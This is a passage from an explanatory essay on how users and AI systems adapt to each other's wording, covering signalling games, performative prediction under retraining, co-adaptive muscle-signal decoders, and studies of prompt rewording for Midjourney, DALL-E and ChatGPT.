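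The coin toss lets the drafting pair get unstuck. Suppose the user has lately used "tidy" to ask for shortening, which leaves "smooth" idle, and the system last read "polish" as a request for correct grammar. She wants a formal tone and tries "smooth". The system shortens the text, but "polish" failed last time too, so the two words tie and the coin toss may leave her with "smooth". Eventually the system tries reading "smooth" as a request for formality, and it works. Under simple reinforcement, her first failed attempt with "smooth" would not have made her any more likely to use it again.

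Catteeuw and Manderick (2014) prove that an even simpler rule always reaches the best possible communication. Their players change their behaviour only after a success and never abandon anything that has once succeeded. This takes about *N*³ rounds when there are *N* equally common intents, or roughly 500 rounds for eight intents. The rule's weakness is that the right response to an intent may change. *Learning to signal in a dynamic world* studies a game where the right response does change, and finds that players who use simple reinforcement fail to learn. Players who gradually discount older experience do learn, although the meanings of their signals drift over time.

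So the optimistic argument needs a more careful third step. Both sides have to give up what keeps failing, and at least one has to experiment even when nothing seems wrong.

### Switching at the same time

A user and a system can stay mismatched if both give up their own usage at the same time. Suppose a user says "clear" when she wants an email archived and "remove" when she wants it deleted, and the system reads both words the other way round. Every request fails, so both swap their two meanings. Now she says "remove" for archiving, but the system takes it to mean deleting. If both swap after every failure, they never match, though either could solve the problem by not swapping when the other does.

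Say that after each failure the user swaps with probability *a* and the system with probability *b*. They match as soon as exactly one of them swaps, so the chance of fixing the problem in any round is

$$p=a(1-b)+b(1-a)$$

and the average wait is 1/*p* rounds. If each swaps with probability one half, *p* is one half and they match after two rounds on average. If both are quick to swap (0.9 each), it takes 5.6 rounds. If one swaps with probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, it takes only 1.2, and if one always swaps and the other never does, it takes one. Two quick learners can do worse here than a quick one and a slow one.

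*The efficacy of human learning in Lewis-Skyrms signaling games* (2021) describes a revolving-door problem for players who keep a pairing while it works and change it at the first failure. With two intents and two phrases, there are 16 combinations of the players' rules, and two of these are signalling systems, in which every signal is understood correctly. From any of the other 14, the players keep changing their rules forever without reaching a signalling system. Averaged over random starting points, their success rate is 50%, the same as guessing. In larger games they escape eventually, but it can take a very long time. Even when they have a signalling system, a single misreading by the receiver makes both players change something, which typically sets off further errors.

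The paper's remedy, which it calls inertia, is for players to change a pairing only after a set number of failures in a row. If at least one player waits for two or more, they reach a signalling system with probability one. This holds even if both wait for the same number, because the user counts failures for each intent and the system counts them for each phrase, so the two counts soon fall out of step. If the counts stayed in step, both players would swap at every second failure and be no better off. In simulations with two intents, all the pairs with inertia that the paper tested were close to full success within 90 rounds. The best number of failures to wait for was about three with two intents, six with five, and eight with ten. Pairs usually did better when the two players waited for different numbers of failures.

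Cochran and Barrett found that people's choices in the laboratory fit this patient rule well. The rule works less well when there are fewer phrases than intents. With three intents and two phrases, as in the "MSU" example, urn learners reach the maximum success rate of two thirds and stay there, while patient switchers keep looking for a perfect arrangement that doesn't exist. People also had trouble with that game.

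A user and a retrained model could easily have the same problem. Suppose the developer collects Monday's failures and releases a corrected model on Friday. By Wednesday, the user has already learned to phrase the request the other way. Engineers have seen an oscillation in Alexa, discussed further in the section on retraining.

### Retraining on users who have adapted

Signalling games are about choosing between separate phrases, but a developer who retrains a model is more often adjusting numbers, and needs to know whether repeated retraining will settle down. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) supplied the main theory. A prediction is *performative* if it influences what it predicts, as when a traffic forecast changes which roads people take.

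Write θ for the model's settings and 𝒟(θ) for the data that people produce when that model is in use. The developer collects the data, finds the settings that would have had the smallest error on it, releases the new model, and starts again:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Here *Z* is a piece of data and ℓ is the *loss*, a measure of the model's error. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it gives rise to returns the same model.

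Suppose a system expects requests of θ words, and users adapt by writing 10 words plus half that number. Each retraining sets θ to the length users actually wrote, so θ becomes 10 + 0.5θ. If θ starts at 25, it goes to 22.5, then 21.25, and settles at 20, where users write as many words as the system expects.

If the half is replaced with 1.2, the same procedure diverges. Users can also react against the system, writing less when it expects more. In the last column below, they write 44 words minus 1.2 times the expected length.

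| Retrainings | 10 + 0.5θ | 10 + 1.2θ | 44 − 1.2θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 22.5 | 40 | 14 |
| 2 | 21.3 | 58 | 27.2 |
| 3 | 20.6 | 79.6 | 11.4 |
| 4 | 20.3 | 105.5 | 30.4 |

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition for convergence. It uses three quantities. The *sensitivity* ε limits how far people's data can move when the model's settings move by one unit. They measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance one would have to shift the data in one set to turn it into the other. The number γ describes how strongly the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the settings or the data change. If

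$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

retraining converges to a single stable point from any start. The proof shows that each retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, so if this is below one, all starting points are drawn together. For squared error, γ and β are equal and the condition is just ε < 1. That covers the users who follow halfway and excludes both of the others.

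When the condition does not hold, retraining may still converge, but it is not guaranteed to. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, makes the same point about the two requirements on the loss. This limits how far the theorem applies to language models, because the loss they minimize is not convex in their weights, let alone strongly convex.

A smaller update can help, depending on how users respond. If the developer moves the expectation only halfway towards what users wrote, the process settles almost at once with users who react against the system (25, 19.5, 20.05). With users who amplify, it still grows, but more slowly (25, 32.5, 40.75 and so on). Older data can also damp the process. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that training on the last two rounds of data, instead of only the latest, can give convergence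 in a somewhat wider range of cases.

Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same data, whenever the developer releases it. This means users respond to the current model with no habits left over from earlier ones. That may be reasonable for the length of users' requests, but it is less reasonable for their wording when they have spent a year learning which phrases work.

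### A stable point can be a bad one

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but it may not be the best one to release, because another model might do better on the data it would produce. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively optimal* if it does best when each model is judged on its own data.

An example from the paper, with numbers added, shows the gap between the stable model and the optimal one. An assistant estimates the chance that a user will want a table in the answer. Without the assistant's influence, 70% of office users and 30% of home users would want one. For each percentage point the estimate moves away from 50%, the share of users who want a table moves 0.2 points in the same direction. The stable model estimates 75% for office users, and 75% of them then want a table. The optimal model estimates 83%, and about 77% want one. Although the optimal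 model's estimate is too high, its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because its estimates make users more predictable. "Optimal" here refers only to the developer's measure of error, which doesn't cover whether the extra users were better off with a table.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that the stable and optimal models are close together when the loss curves strongly and people's data changes little in response to the model. But the limit on the distance between them can be too loose to be very useful. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that the only stable model can be the worst possible one, even where the condition for convergence holds.

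For example, suppose a shorthand could benefit both users and the system. Let θ, between 0 and 1, be how far the system supports it, and suppose users' take-up is 0.75θ. The net benefit is support times take-up, minus a penalty of θ²/2 for supporting the shorthand. At full support, this is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. If the developer then retrains the system for the current take-up of 0.75, the best level of support is 0.75. Take-up then falls to 0.56 and the net benefit to 0.14, and the next retraining lowers support to 0.56. Further retraining drives support, take-up and net benefit towards zero. Each update is the best one for the take-up at the time, but the process still converges, consistent with the theorem, on the level of support with the lowest net benefit.

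Sometimes no stable model exists. Perdomo and colleagues give a case in which the outcome is 0 if the model's prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower, so retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes results showing that a mixture of models can be stable even when no single model is. The developer then chooses at random which one to use. This works for a forecast but is an odd solution for language. If "clear" means archive on some days and delete on others, the average may be stable, but users have no convention to rely on.

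### Experiments with muscle signals

Much of the experimental work on two learners adapting at once uses devices that people control with brain or muscle signals. In *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, by Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues, a person wears sensors on the forearm and tenses muscles to keep a cursor on a target. A program called a *decoder* turns the muscle signals into cursor movements. The decoder updates while the person is using it, and the person changes how they use their muscles in response, according to *Federated Learning in Offline and Online EMG Decoding* (2025), which reuses the task.

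Madduri and colleagues treated the person and the decoder as two players in a game and varied the decoder's settings, including its learning rate (how far it moves with each update) and a penalty that discourages large values in the decoder. Both settings affected how well people controlled the cursor and what they did with their muscles. Gillam (2026), in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, presents the work as a principled way to design interfaces that adapt to their users. The main result here is that the speed of the machine's learning can change how the person behaves as well as how quickly the pair improves.

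In *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Waggoner (2026) argues that the experiment recovers the joint behaviour of person and decoder but does not, in general, determine how the person adapts. In the request-length example, suppose the system expects 30 words and users write 25. They might be writing 10 words plus half the expected length, or 40 words minus half of it. Both rules give 25, but they predict opposite reactions to the next update. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to set the expectation independently of what users had been writing. The same problem affects anyone who tries to work out from chat logs whether users are adapting to a model that is itself changing.

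Earlier experiments with brain signals had shown that people can learn to control a cursor through a fixed decoder, but *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space* (2016) proves that, under mild assumptions, learning on both sides can do better. One of its examples is a person learning how to put queries to a search engine, so some of the theory extends to words. The lesson about learning rates probably does too, which would mean that a developer who decides how often and how far to update a model also influences how its users write.

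The feedback doesn't carry over as well to a language model, which has no known target to measure against. In the experiments, the experimenters put the target on the screen, so they always know where the person is trying to go, and the decoder can learn from the distance between the cursor and the target.

Words also come with meanings. "Polish" means something to both the user and a language model before they interact, whereas a new pattern of muscle activity, much like a signal in Lewis's game, has no meaning until the person and decoder establish one. This should make it rarer for the user and model to start with opposite readings, and it gives rare intents a chance of being understood that they wouldn't have if every phrase started without a meaning. It may also make a poor pairing of phrase and meaning harder to change if both sides started with it.

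When a decoder turns muscle activity into cursor movement, a small change in the activity moves the cursor slightly, so the decoder can update by a small amount and get a slightly different result. But there is often nothing halfway between archiving an email and deleting it. A system can gradually change its reading of "clear" only by archiving on some occasions and deleting on others, or by asking the user which she meant.

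## How people reword requests for a fixed model

Users often have to do all the adapting. A fixed model can still respond to earlier turns of a conversation, but some image generators process each request separately, so only the user's wording can change from one attempt to the next.

A new wording can do three things. It may add missing information. In an example from *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2023), someone asked the image generator Midjourney for a "boy", then changed this to "young man 18 age". It may use a capability the user has just discovered. *Learning to Prompt* (Lin, 2025) found that users put more colour words in their prompts when a new version of Midjourney became better at interpreting them. Or it may allow for a quirk of the model. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *Collection of Dall-E 3 prompting tips, issues and bugs (check first post)*,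 recommends "close to us" instead of "close to the camera" because the latter can make the image model DALL-E 3 draw a camera.

A reworded prompt is a poor record of how people naturally express themselves only when they changed it to suit a model's quirk. "Young man 18 age" would tell a human illustrator more than "boy" does, and someone who asks for neon colours presumably wants them. The same person's older prompts may have left the colours out, but the user still meant what they wrote. The user who wrote "close to us", however, chose it only to stop DALL-E 3 drawing a camera, and an illustrator would have understood the original wording.

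Users may include the same phrase for different reasons. "Highly detailed" may describe the picture a user wants, or the user may have copied it from a forum because it seems to improve every picture. The prompt alone doesn't show which, a problem for most attempts to study adaptation from logs.

### Talking to computers before language models

People adopted computers' words long before anyone wrote prompts. In the 1990s, the psychologist Susan Brennan had people query a database in typed or spoken English while a hidden person played the computer. If someone used a different term from the system's, the system either used its own term in the answer or asked whether the user meant that term. People adopted the system's term in both cases, but more reliably when it asked.

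Human partners pick up each other's words too, as the tangram pairs did. Branigan (2010) reviewed the evidence on computers and concluded that people generally copy a computer's language more than another person's, and that they do more of this copying to make themselves understood. In a 2011 study by Branigan and colleagues, participants named pictures with a partner whose words came from a script. Some thought the partner was a person and others thought it was a computer. People repeated the partner's words more often when they thought it was a computer, and more often still when they thought it was a basic one. They were adapting to what they expected the system to understand, before it had misunderstood anything.

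People's experience of a system also affects how much of its wording they adopt. In a later experiment, a conversational agent accepted only its own words from some participants, but also accepted suitable synonyms from others. Everyone adopted some of its words, but people adopted more once they had learned that it understood nothing else. Stoyanchev and Stent (2009), in *Concept Form Adaptation in Human-Computer Dialog*, found that users of Let's Go!, a working telephone-style spoken dialogue system, similarly adapted to the form in which it stated times. They suggest that designers can use this to steer people towards words that the software recognises more accurately.

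Users can also adapt in ways that backfire. In the 1990s, Sharon Oviatt and colleagues staged speech recognition errors and compared how people said the same thing before and after an error. The repeats had more and longer pauses and more deliberate, over-clear pronunciation. Earlier work had linked this style to more recognition errors, though it might help a human listener in a noisy room. So a speaker who tried hard to be clear could make the next error more likely, which is a particular burden for people whose dialect the software already misrecognises.

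### What Midjourney users changed

Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied whether people adapt their prompts to a frozen model, which cannot adapt to them. They collected messages from a public Midjourney channel on the chat platform Discord in early 2023 and grouped the prompts into 107,051 threads, each meant to hold one user's attempts at one picture. Two consecutive prompts went into the same thread if one contained the other or if they shared more than 30% of their combined words.

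Midjourney returned four small pictures for each prompt, and a user who liked one could ask for a larger version. Users did this for 25% of prompts, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues took it as a sign of satisfaction. In the terms used earlier, it measures agreement and not success at the original intent, because nobody knows what picture the user first had in mind. (They also mention users who enlarge a picture because it is so bad that it's funny.)

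The prompts behind the enlarged pictures differed a little from the rest:

| Average per prompt | User enlarged a picture | User did not |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 16.7 | 14.8 |
| Words per sentence | 14.2 | 12.6 |
| Share of "magic words" | 10.9% | 9.6% |
| Repeated words, relative to length | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Perplexity | 2,173 | 2,855 |

"Magic words" are terms popular in prompts, such as "8K" and "highly detailed", that add no obvious content. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text's wording is according to a language model, in this case GPT-2. The concreteness of the words made no significant difference.

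Over the first ten prompts of long threads, all five features moved towards the values in the middle column. Prompts got longer and more repetitive, for example, and their perplexity fell. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think users were adding details they had left out, which would explain the longer prompts and sentences. They think users were also adopting language that suited Midjourney, which would explain the magic words, the repetition and the lower perplexity.

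The evidence for the first part is good. The second is less certain, particularly where it relies on perplexity. Perplexity was measured with GPT-2 rather than Midjourney, so a lower score could simply mean that the text is more ordinary English. Longer texts also tend to have lower perplexity, as the paper acknowledges. The magic words are better evidence, since their share rose even as the prompts grew. But popular words aren't necessarily effective, and users may have been adapting to each other's advice as much as to the model.

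The researchers also trained a classifier to predict from the text of a prompt alone whether the user would enlarge a picture. It was right 58.2% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. A classifier given only the pictures was right 55.6% of the time. Wording is therefore weakly associated with satisfaction, but the association may have little to do with style. Some subjects may be easier to draw than others, and practised users may both write differently and enlarge more pictures.

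Most people hardly adapted, because they stopped too soon. The average thread had 1.58 prompts. The rising trends come from the 645 threads with at least ten prompts, which were 0.6% of the total and came from unusually persistent users. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Copilot users barely changed over six months, which is closer to how most people behaved here than the rising trends are.

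Prompts also seemed to converge on a preferred length. Threads whose last prompt was longer than their first had started with a relatively short one, threads whose last prompt was shorter had started with a relatively long one, and both groups ended with prompts of about the same length. Grouping the threads this way guarantees part of the pattern. Even if people varied prompt length at random, threads with short first prompts would be more likely to end with longer ones. But random variation alone would not make both groups end at about the same length, so people may still have a preferred length.

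For users who do persist, seeing each picture before writing the next prompt probably helps a lot. Lin estimated the benefit by modelling prompt writing as a search, in which a disappointing picture lowers the user's expectations of similar prompts. In this model, which covers landscape pictures, users who had to submit prompts from a list fixed in advance would need about four times as many (313% more). The true saving in prompts may be smaller, because the search ends only when the user reaches the same final prompt as in the real data, even if a different one would have pleased them just as much.

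### Running old prompts on a new model

Logs from a frozen model show how users changed their prompts but not how much the changes improved the results. A *replay* can help when a new version comes out. Researchers run prompts written for the old version on the new one, and often run prompts written for the new version on the old one too. Comparing the four combinations of prompt set and version separates the effect of the wording from the effect of the model.

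Lin ran prompts written for the third version of Midjourney, released in July 2022, on the fourth, released that November, and vice versa. Lin took the final prompts from 1,000 sessions with each version and paired them by similarity, so that a prompt for a robot would be matched with another prompt for a robot. GPT-4o described every image, and another model turned each description into a vector, a list of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together. Lin used the vectors to measure how far changing the prompt or the model moved the result from the old image towards the new one in each pair. Changing only the prompt covered 73% of the distance on average, and changing only the model covered 20%. The remaining 7% came from combining the two changes.

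Lin measured how much the content of the images changed, not whether they got better, so the 73% is not rewording's share of the improvement. The two robot images also came from different sessions, and their users may have wanted different robots. Even if Midjourney had not changed at all, the images would still have differed, and the calculation would have attributed 100% of the difference to the prompts. The 73% therefore combines adaptation to the new version with ordinary differences in what people asked for.

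### Two experiments with a common goal

An experimenter can avoid this by giving everyone the same goal. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) did so in two online experiments, reported in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. The final sample was 3,750 participants, who wrote nearly 37,000 prompts. In December 2023, 1,893 people tried to reproduce one of 15 pictures as closely as possible. In the summer of 2025, 1,857 others designed a logo from one of 15 short briefs. One brief, for a family brewery in Vermont, required a pine tree, hops and barley.

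The software randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with automatic rewriting of prompts, and didn't tell them which. Each person had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts to copy a picture. They earned $4, plus an $8 bonus if their best picture was in the top 20%. The models had no memory of earlier prompts, and the instructions explained this. Even so, second attempts were worse than first attempts, apparently because many people referred back to their first prompt as if the model could remember it. Most had stopped doing this by the third attempt. Frequent users of generative AI did worse on average than people who rarely used it.

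For the copying task, Jahani and colleagues compared each result with the target using CLIP, a neural network that turns pictures into vectors. The more closely the two vectors pointed in the same direction, the higher the score. They generated ten pictures from every prompt and averaged the scores, because the same prompt can produce both good and poor pictures. The logos had no target, so a language model, GPT-4.1 nano, made nearly 21 million comparisons between pairs of logos. The researchers converted the results into scores, much as chess ratings are calculated from the results of games.

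People who used DALL-E 3 did better at both tasks, and the replays show why. The table gives average scores relative to those of DALL-E 2 users on DALL-E 2. The two columns use different scales.

| Prompts written for | Model that ran them | Copying a picture | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 | +0.748 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0164 | +0.808 |
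| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | +0.0020 (not significant) | −0.013 (not significant) |

In the copying task, running the old prompts on the new model produced 51% of the gain, and writing prompts for the new model produced another 48%. The researchers estimated the parts separately, so they don't sum to exactly 100%. With the logos, the new model alone produced 92.7% of the gain, and the prompts contributed 7.2%, which was not significantly different from zero.

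The estimate that prompting accounts for half of the gain in the copying task is rough. The p-value for the prompting part is 0.024, which implies a 95% interval from about 0.001 to 0.015, or between 6% and 90% of the gain. For the logos, the same calculation puts prompting's contribution at no more than about 16%, so the two tasks probably differ.

People changed their prompts about equally when copying pictures and when designing logos. DALL-E 3 users wrote prompts about 24% longer than DALL-E 2 users for the first task and 25% longer for the second, and they built more on their previous attempts. The share of nouns and adjectives stayed about the same, which suggests the extra words were not padding. Jahani and colleagues attribute the difference in results between the two tasks to their goals. In their explanation, detail helps when there is one right picture, but a logo can be good in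 many ways, and the model can supply most of them.

The scoring method may also have hidden some of the benefit. The judge checked which logo better met the brief, not which was closer to what the participant had in mind, so someone who wanted the pine tree on the left and found the words to put it there would get no credit. The researchers also tried human judges, but they often disagreed so much that their rankings would have been unstable.

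The bottom row of the table shows that DALL-E 3 users' prompts were no better than anyone else's on DALL-E 2, so these users had not simply learned to write better prompts in general. They could have discovered a new capability, since the older model presumably couldn't act on the extra detail. They could also have found a quirk of DALL-E 3, which would be equally useless on another model. The steady share of nouns and adjectives favours capability. Giving both sets of prompts to human illustrators would be a stronger test. If the DALL-E 3 prompts helped them too, the added words would be carrying information and not just exploiting a quirk.

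### When a better model makes people try less

Jahani and colleagues also offer a small mathematical model of how an upgrade affects effort. Let θ be the capacity of the AI model, *s* the user's skill, and *x* the effort that goes into the prompt. The quality of the result is

$$Q=1-e^{-\theta s x}$$

so more effort always helps, but each additional unit helps less. Every unit costs the user *k*. The user chooses the effort that makes $Q-kx$ as large as possible, which gives

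$$x^*=\frac{1}{\theta s}\ln\frac{\theta s}{k},\qquad Q^*=1-\frac{k}{\theta s}$$

Suppose an upgrade raises the model's capacity from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$. The *model effect* is the gain from running the old prompt on the new model, and the *prompting effect* is the further gain or loss once the user chooses a new level of effort.

In an example with $k=0.15$, an upgrade raises capacity times skill from 0.2 to 0.4. Before the upgrade, the user puts in 1.44 units of effort and gets a quality of $1-0.15/0.2=0.25$. With the same effort on the new model, quality is $1-e^{-0.4\times1.44}=0.4375$, so the model effect is 0.1875. The user then finds it worthwhile to raise effort to 2.45, which raises quality to $1-0.15/0.4=0.625$, so the prompting effect is also 0.1875. Each effect accounts for half the gain, much as in the copying task.

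That even split depends on the cost of effort:

| Cost *k* | Effort before and after | Quality before | Old prompt, new model | Quality after | Model effect | Prompting effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.44 → 2.45 | 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.625 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.10 | 3.47 → 3.47 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 14.98 → 9.22 | 0.95 | 0.9975 | 0.975 | 0.0475 | −0.0225 |

If effort is little burden to the user, they were already getting close to perfect quality with the old model. The upgrade lets them cut their effort by more than a third and still get a slightly better result than before, though not as good as it would be with the same effort as before. This is sensible because they value the effort they save more than the quality they give up.

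The paper's appendix shows that this result is not specific to those numbers. Its formula for the prompting effect of a small upgrade contains the factor $1-\ln(\theta s/k)$, which is negative whenever θ*s* is more than about 2.7 times *k*. Jahani and colleagues assume that *k* is close to zero, because rewording a prompt takes little time. Under that assumption, their formula implies that people with a better model will put in less effort and the prompting effect will be negative. In the experiment, however, people with the better model wrote longer prompts and benefited from them.

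The formula is meant only as an illustration, and it probably leaves out discovery. The user in the formula already knows what the new model can do and only has to decide how hard to try. The participants didn't know which model they had, so they had to find out from the pictures whether more detail would help. A person who discovers that DALL-E 3 can act on a description of the lighting has a reason to write one, even if they were already trying as hard as seemed worthwhile.

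The evidence better supported another implication of the formula, that an upgrade should narrow the gap between good and poor results because the good ones have less room to improve. In the copying task, the estimated gain was about 0.022 at the bottom of the range of results and about 0.010 at the top. The model effect on its own also narrowed the gap, but the researchers found no clear pattern for the prompting effect.

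### Rewriting prompts automatically

A developer can have software reword users' prompts so that users don't have to learn what suits the model, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 3 from the start. Ramesh, of OpenAI, describes how earlier image models often ignored words or confused their meaning, and blames the poor captions in their training data. OpenAI therefore trained DALL-E 3 on long, descriptive captions that another model had generated. Most people don't write like that, which is presumably one reason OpenAI added a step that expands what they type. Willison (2023) noted in *Now add a walrus* that people using ChatGPT did not prompt DALL-E 3 directly. When developers connected their own software to DALL-E 3, GPT-4 rewrote their prompts by default.

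Jahani and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite prompts in one of their three conditions, without telling the participants. In the copying task, rewriting reduced the gain from using DALL-E 3 instead of DALL-E 2 by 58% (95% interval 40 to 76%), from 0.0164 to 0.0069. GPT-4 often added details or changed the phrasing in ways that made the result less like the target. In the logo task, rewriting raised scores by 3.2%, but the interval ran from −5.6% to 12.1%, so it may have made no difference.

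The harm in the copying task may be larger than 58%, because GPT-4 also rewrote some of the comparison group's prompts, even though the researchers had put a hidden instruction before each one telling it not to.

Hidden rewriting also makes it harder for the user to learn. Suppose someone takes "dramatic" out of a prompt and the sky stays dramatic. DALL-E 3 might draw skies that way by default, or GPT-4 might have put the word back. These call for different responses, but the user can't see which happened. The user has to learn the rule *S* for the rewriting software and image model together, so *S* can change if the developer adjusts the rewriting instructions, even when the image model is frozen.

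Showing users the rewritten prompt would let them correct it. It would also teach them to write the same way, which might make their own prompts less natural.

### What a new release does to old habits

Lin's data show most clearly how users' habits change when a model does. Lin compared 500 heavy Midjourney users' last 50 prompts each before the release of version 4 with their first 50 afterwards. They used fewer words such as "realistic" and "detailed" and fewer names of rendering software, such as "octane render", because the new version produced realistic, detailed pictures without them. They used more words for colours and photography, such as "shutter speed", which the new version interpreted better.

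Users also changed how they phrased their prompts. Someone who would have written "cat, blue shirt, sitting at table, white background" for version 3 could now write "a cat wearing a blue shirt sitting at a table with a white background". The average prompt grew by 3.3 words from 19.6, and about a third of the extra words were common ones like "a" and "the".

Adaptation can also bring people closer to natural expression. Don-Yehiya and colleagues worry that users drift towards the language a model responds to best, and that developers who train on those users' prompts will reinforce the drift. Lin's users instead dropped old tricks and wrote fuller sentences because the model had become better at handling them. These users weren't typical, since Lin chose only people who had written at least 50 prompts for each of four successive versions, which left out anyone who gave up when their habits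 stopped working in a new version.

Habits learned on an old model can be harmless, wasteful or damaging on a new one. In Jahani and colleagues' experiments, prompts written for DALL-E 2 still gave better results on DALL-E 3 than on DALL-E 2. But people who kept using them in the copying task would have missed about half of the available gain without seeing anything go wrong.

With language models, old habits can do more harm, because a new release can turn a useful workaround into a mistake. In its 2025 prompting guide for GPT-4.1, OpenAI warned developers that the model followed instructions more literally than its predecessors, which had inferred more freely what people wanted. It added that capital letters and offers of a tip, both popular tricks, could make the model apply an instruction too strictly. Later that year, Anthropic advised developers using Claude Opus 4.5 to replace emphatic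 commands with ordinary ones, since wording that had stopped older models from neglecting a tool could make this one overuse it. Google told developers to keep prompts for Gemini 3 short and direct, because it might over-analyse elaborate prompts designed for older models. These are company recommendations, not experimental evidence, and newer models have since replaced all three.

Users may also adapt to effects that aren't there. Some people believe a model works better if they are polite to it, and others believe it works better if they are rude. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions, each worded in five tones. Its accuracy ranged from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 84.8% for very rude ones, a difference of two questions. In *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues asked GPT-4o and a smaller model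 difficult science questions many times. Politeness made a large difference on some questions, but it helped on some and hurt on others, and these effects largely cancelled out.

Either belief could easily take hold. A user who adds "please" and gets a better answer will tend to add it again, just as players in a signalling game repeat whatever worked. Users rarely resend the same request without "please" to check whether the answer would have improved anyway.

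## Whether people and language models develop shared wording

The image generators in those experiments treated every prompt as new. A chat model has the earlier turns of the conversation in its context window, so it can pick up the user's words while the user picks up the model's. The two might settle on short names that both understand, as the tangram players did, or they might just start to sound alike.

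### Who copies whom

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured copying in WildChat, a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share. For a word or class of words *t*, the score of speaker *B* responding to speaker *A* is

$$\text{Conv}(B\to A,t)=P(B\text{ uses }t\mid A\text{ has just used }t)-P(B\text{ uses }t)$$

Suppose half of a user's messages contain a negation such as "not" or "never". The assistant uses a negation in 60% of its replies to those messages and in 20% of its replies to the others, which makes 40% overall. Its score is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. A score of zero would mean the user's wording made no difference.

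Blevins calculated this for function words (pronouns, articles, negations and so on) and for the 100 most common nouns that have a synonym, so that the speaker could have chosen another word. These are the English results, with two collections of conversations between people for comparison:

| Who is responding | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, to a user | .068 | .442 |
| A user, to ChatGPT | .035 | .141 |
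| People in everyday dialogues | .036 | .132 |
| People asking for technical help | .022 | .104 |
| People giving technical help | .020 | .103 |

In English, ChatGPT copied users' function words about twice as much as they copied its own, and their nouns about three times as much. Users copied ChatGPT roughly as much as people copy each other, but this comparison holds only for English because all the conversations between people were in English. ChatGPT also copied more than its users did in the other seven languages. Across all eight, its scores for copying nouns ranged from .360 to .590, and users' scores ranged from .107 to .144.

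Message length affects these scores. An assistant that uses a preposition in 97% of its replies can't score above 0.03 on prepositions, however closely it follows the user. Any one noun is much rarer, so noun scores can be higher, and a long reply to a question about a file will almost certainly contain the word "file". People giving technical help answer questions about files too, but messages in that collection were only about a tenth as long as those in WildChat. So ChatGPT's noun score is probably high partly because its replies are long.

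An earlier experiment avoids some of these problems. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had sixteen open models take over one speaker's part in existing dialogues, then compared each reply with the person's original one. In 79% of model and dataset combinations, the models reused significantly more of the previous turn's words than the person had. Models trained to follow instructions generally copied less than those without that training, and larger models copied slightly less than smaller ones. Because the amount of copying depends on the model, WildChat's figures, which come from the now old GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, may not apply to newer models.

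*Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) examined 1,319 longer English conversations with GPT-4o and found a somewhat different result for users. It measured how similar each message was to the other side's previous turn and to a random turn from someone else's conversation. The difference between the two similarities shows how far a speaker adapted to that partner. GPT-4o adapted at once, with a difference of 0.171 in its first reply and a steady level of about 0.068 afterward. The users' difference averaged 0.037 and grew by about 0.004 per turn, but this growth was confined to "I" and "you" pronouns.

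Blevins found no consistent trend over the course of a conversation. The two results are compatible, because a user who copies a little at every turn gets a flat score on Blevins's measure even as their wording gradually becomes more like the model's. The pronoun effect may not be copying, however. Chen and colleagues found that people on the telephone also say "I" less as a conversation goes on. Anyone who does this with GPT-4o, which seldom says "I", will move towards its style even if it has no influence on them. The effect is also small, and overall similarity rose in only 50.2% of the conversations.

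Users and AI systems can also converge in meaning while their wording diverges. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, a study of 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong, reports that meaning converged in about 77% of them and wording diverged in about 57%. It also found that the AI adapted more than the users did. Convergence in meaning may mean little more than that both stayed on the subject, which they can do while misunderstanding each other.

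### When a partner is too accommodating

A model that copies heavily can change what people do. In *Human Alignment* (Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues, 2025), 20 people played a game in which two partners each write down a word at the same time, see each other's, and try again until they write the same one, without reusing any words. In successful games, pairs of people needed 6.4 rounds on average, while people paired with GPT-4o needed 8.4. Both kinds of pair succeeded about equally often.

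In one game, the person first wrote "sunshine" and GPT-4o wrote "cellar". In the next round, each chose a word related to the other's, so the person wrote "stairs" and GPT-4o wrote "rays". They didn't match until round seven, when both wrote "door". The second round resembles the email example, where the user and the system each switch to the other's word, "clear" or "remove", after the same failure.

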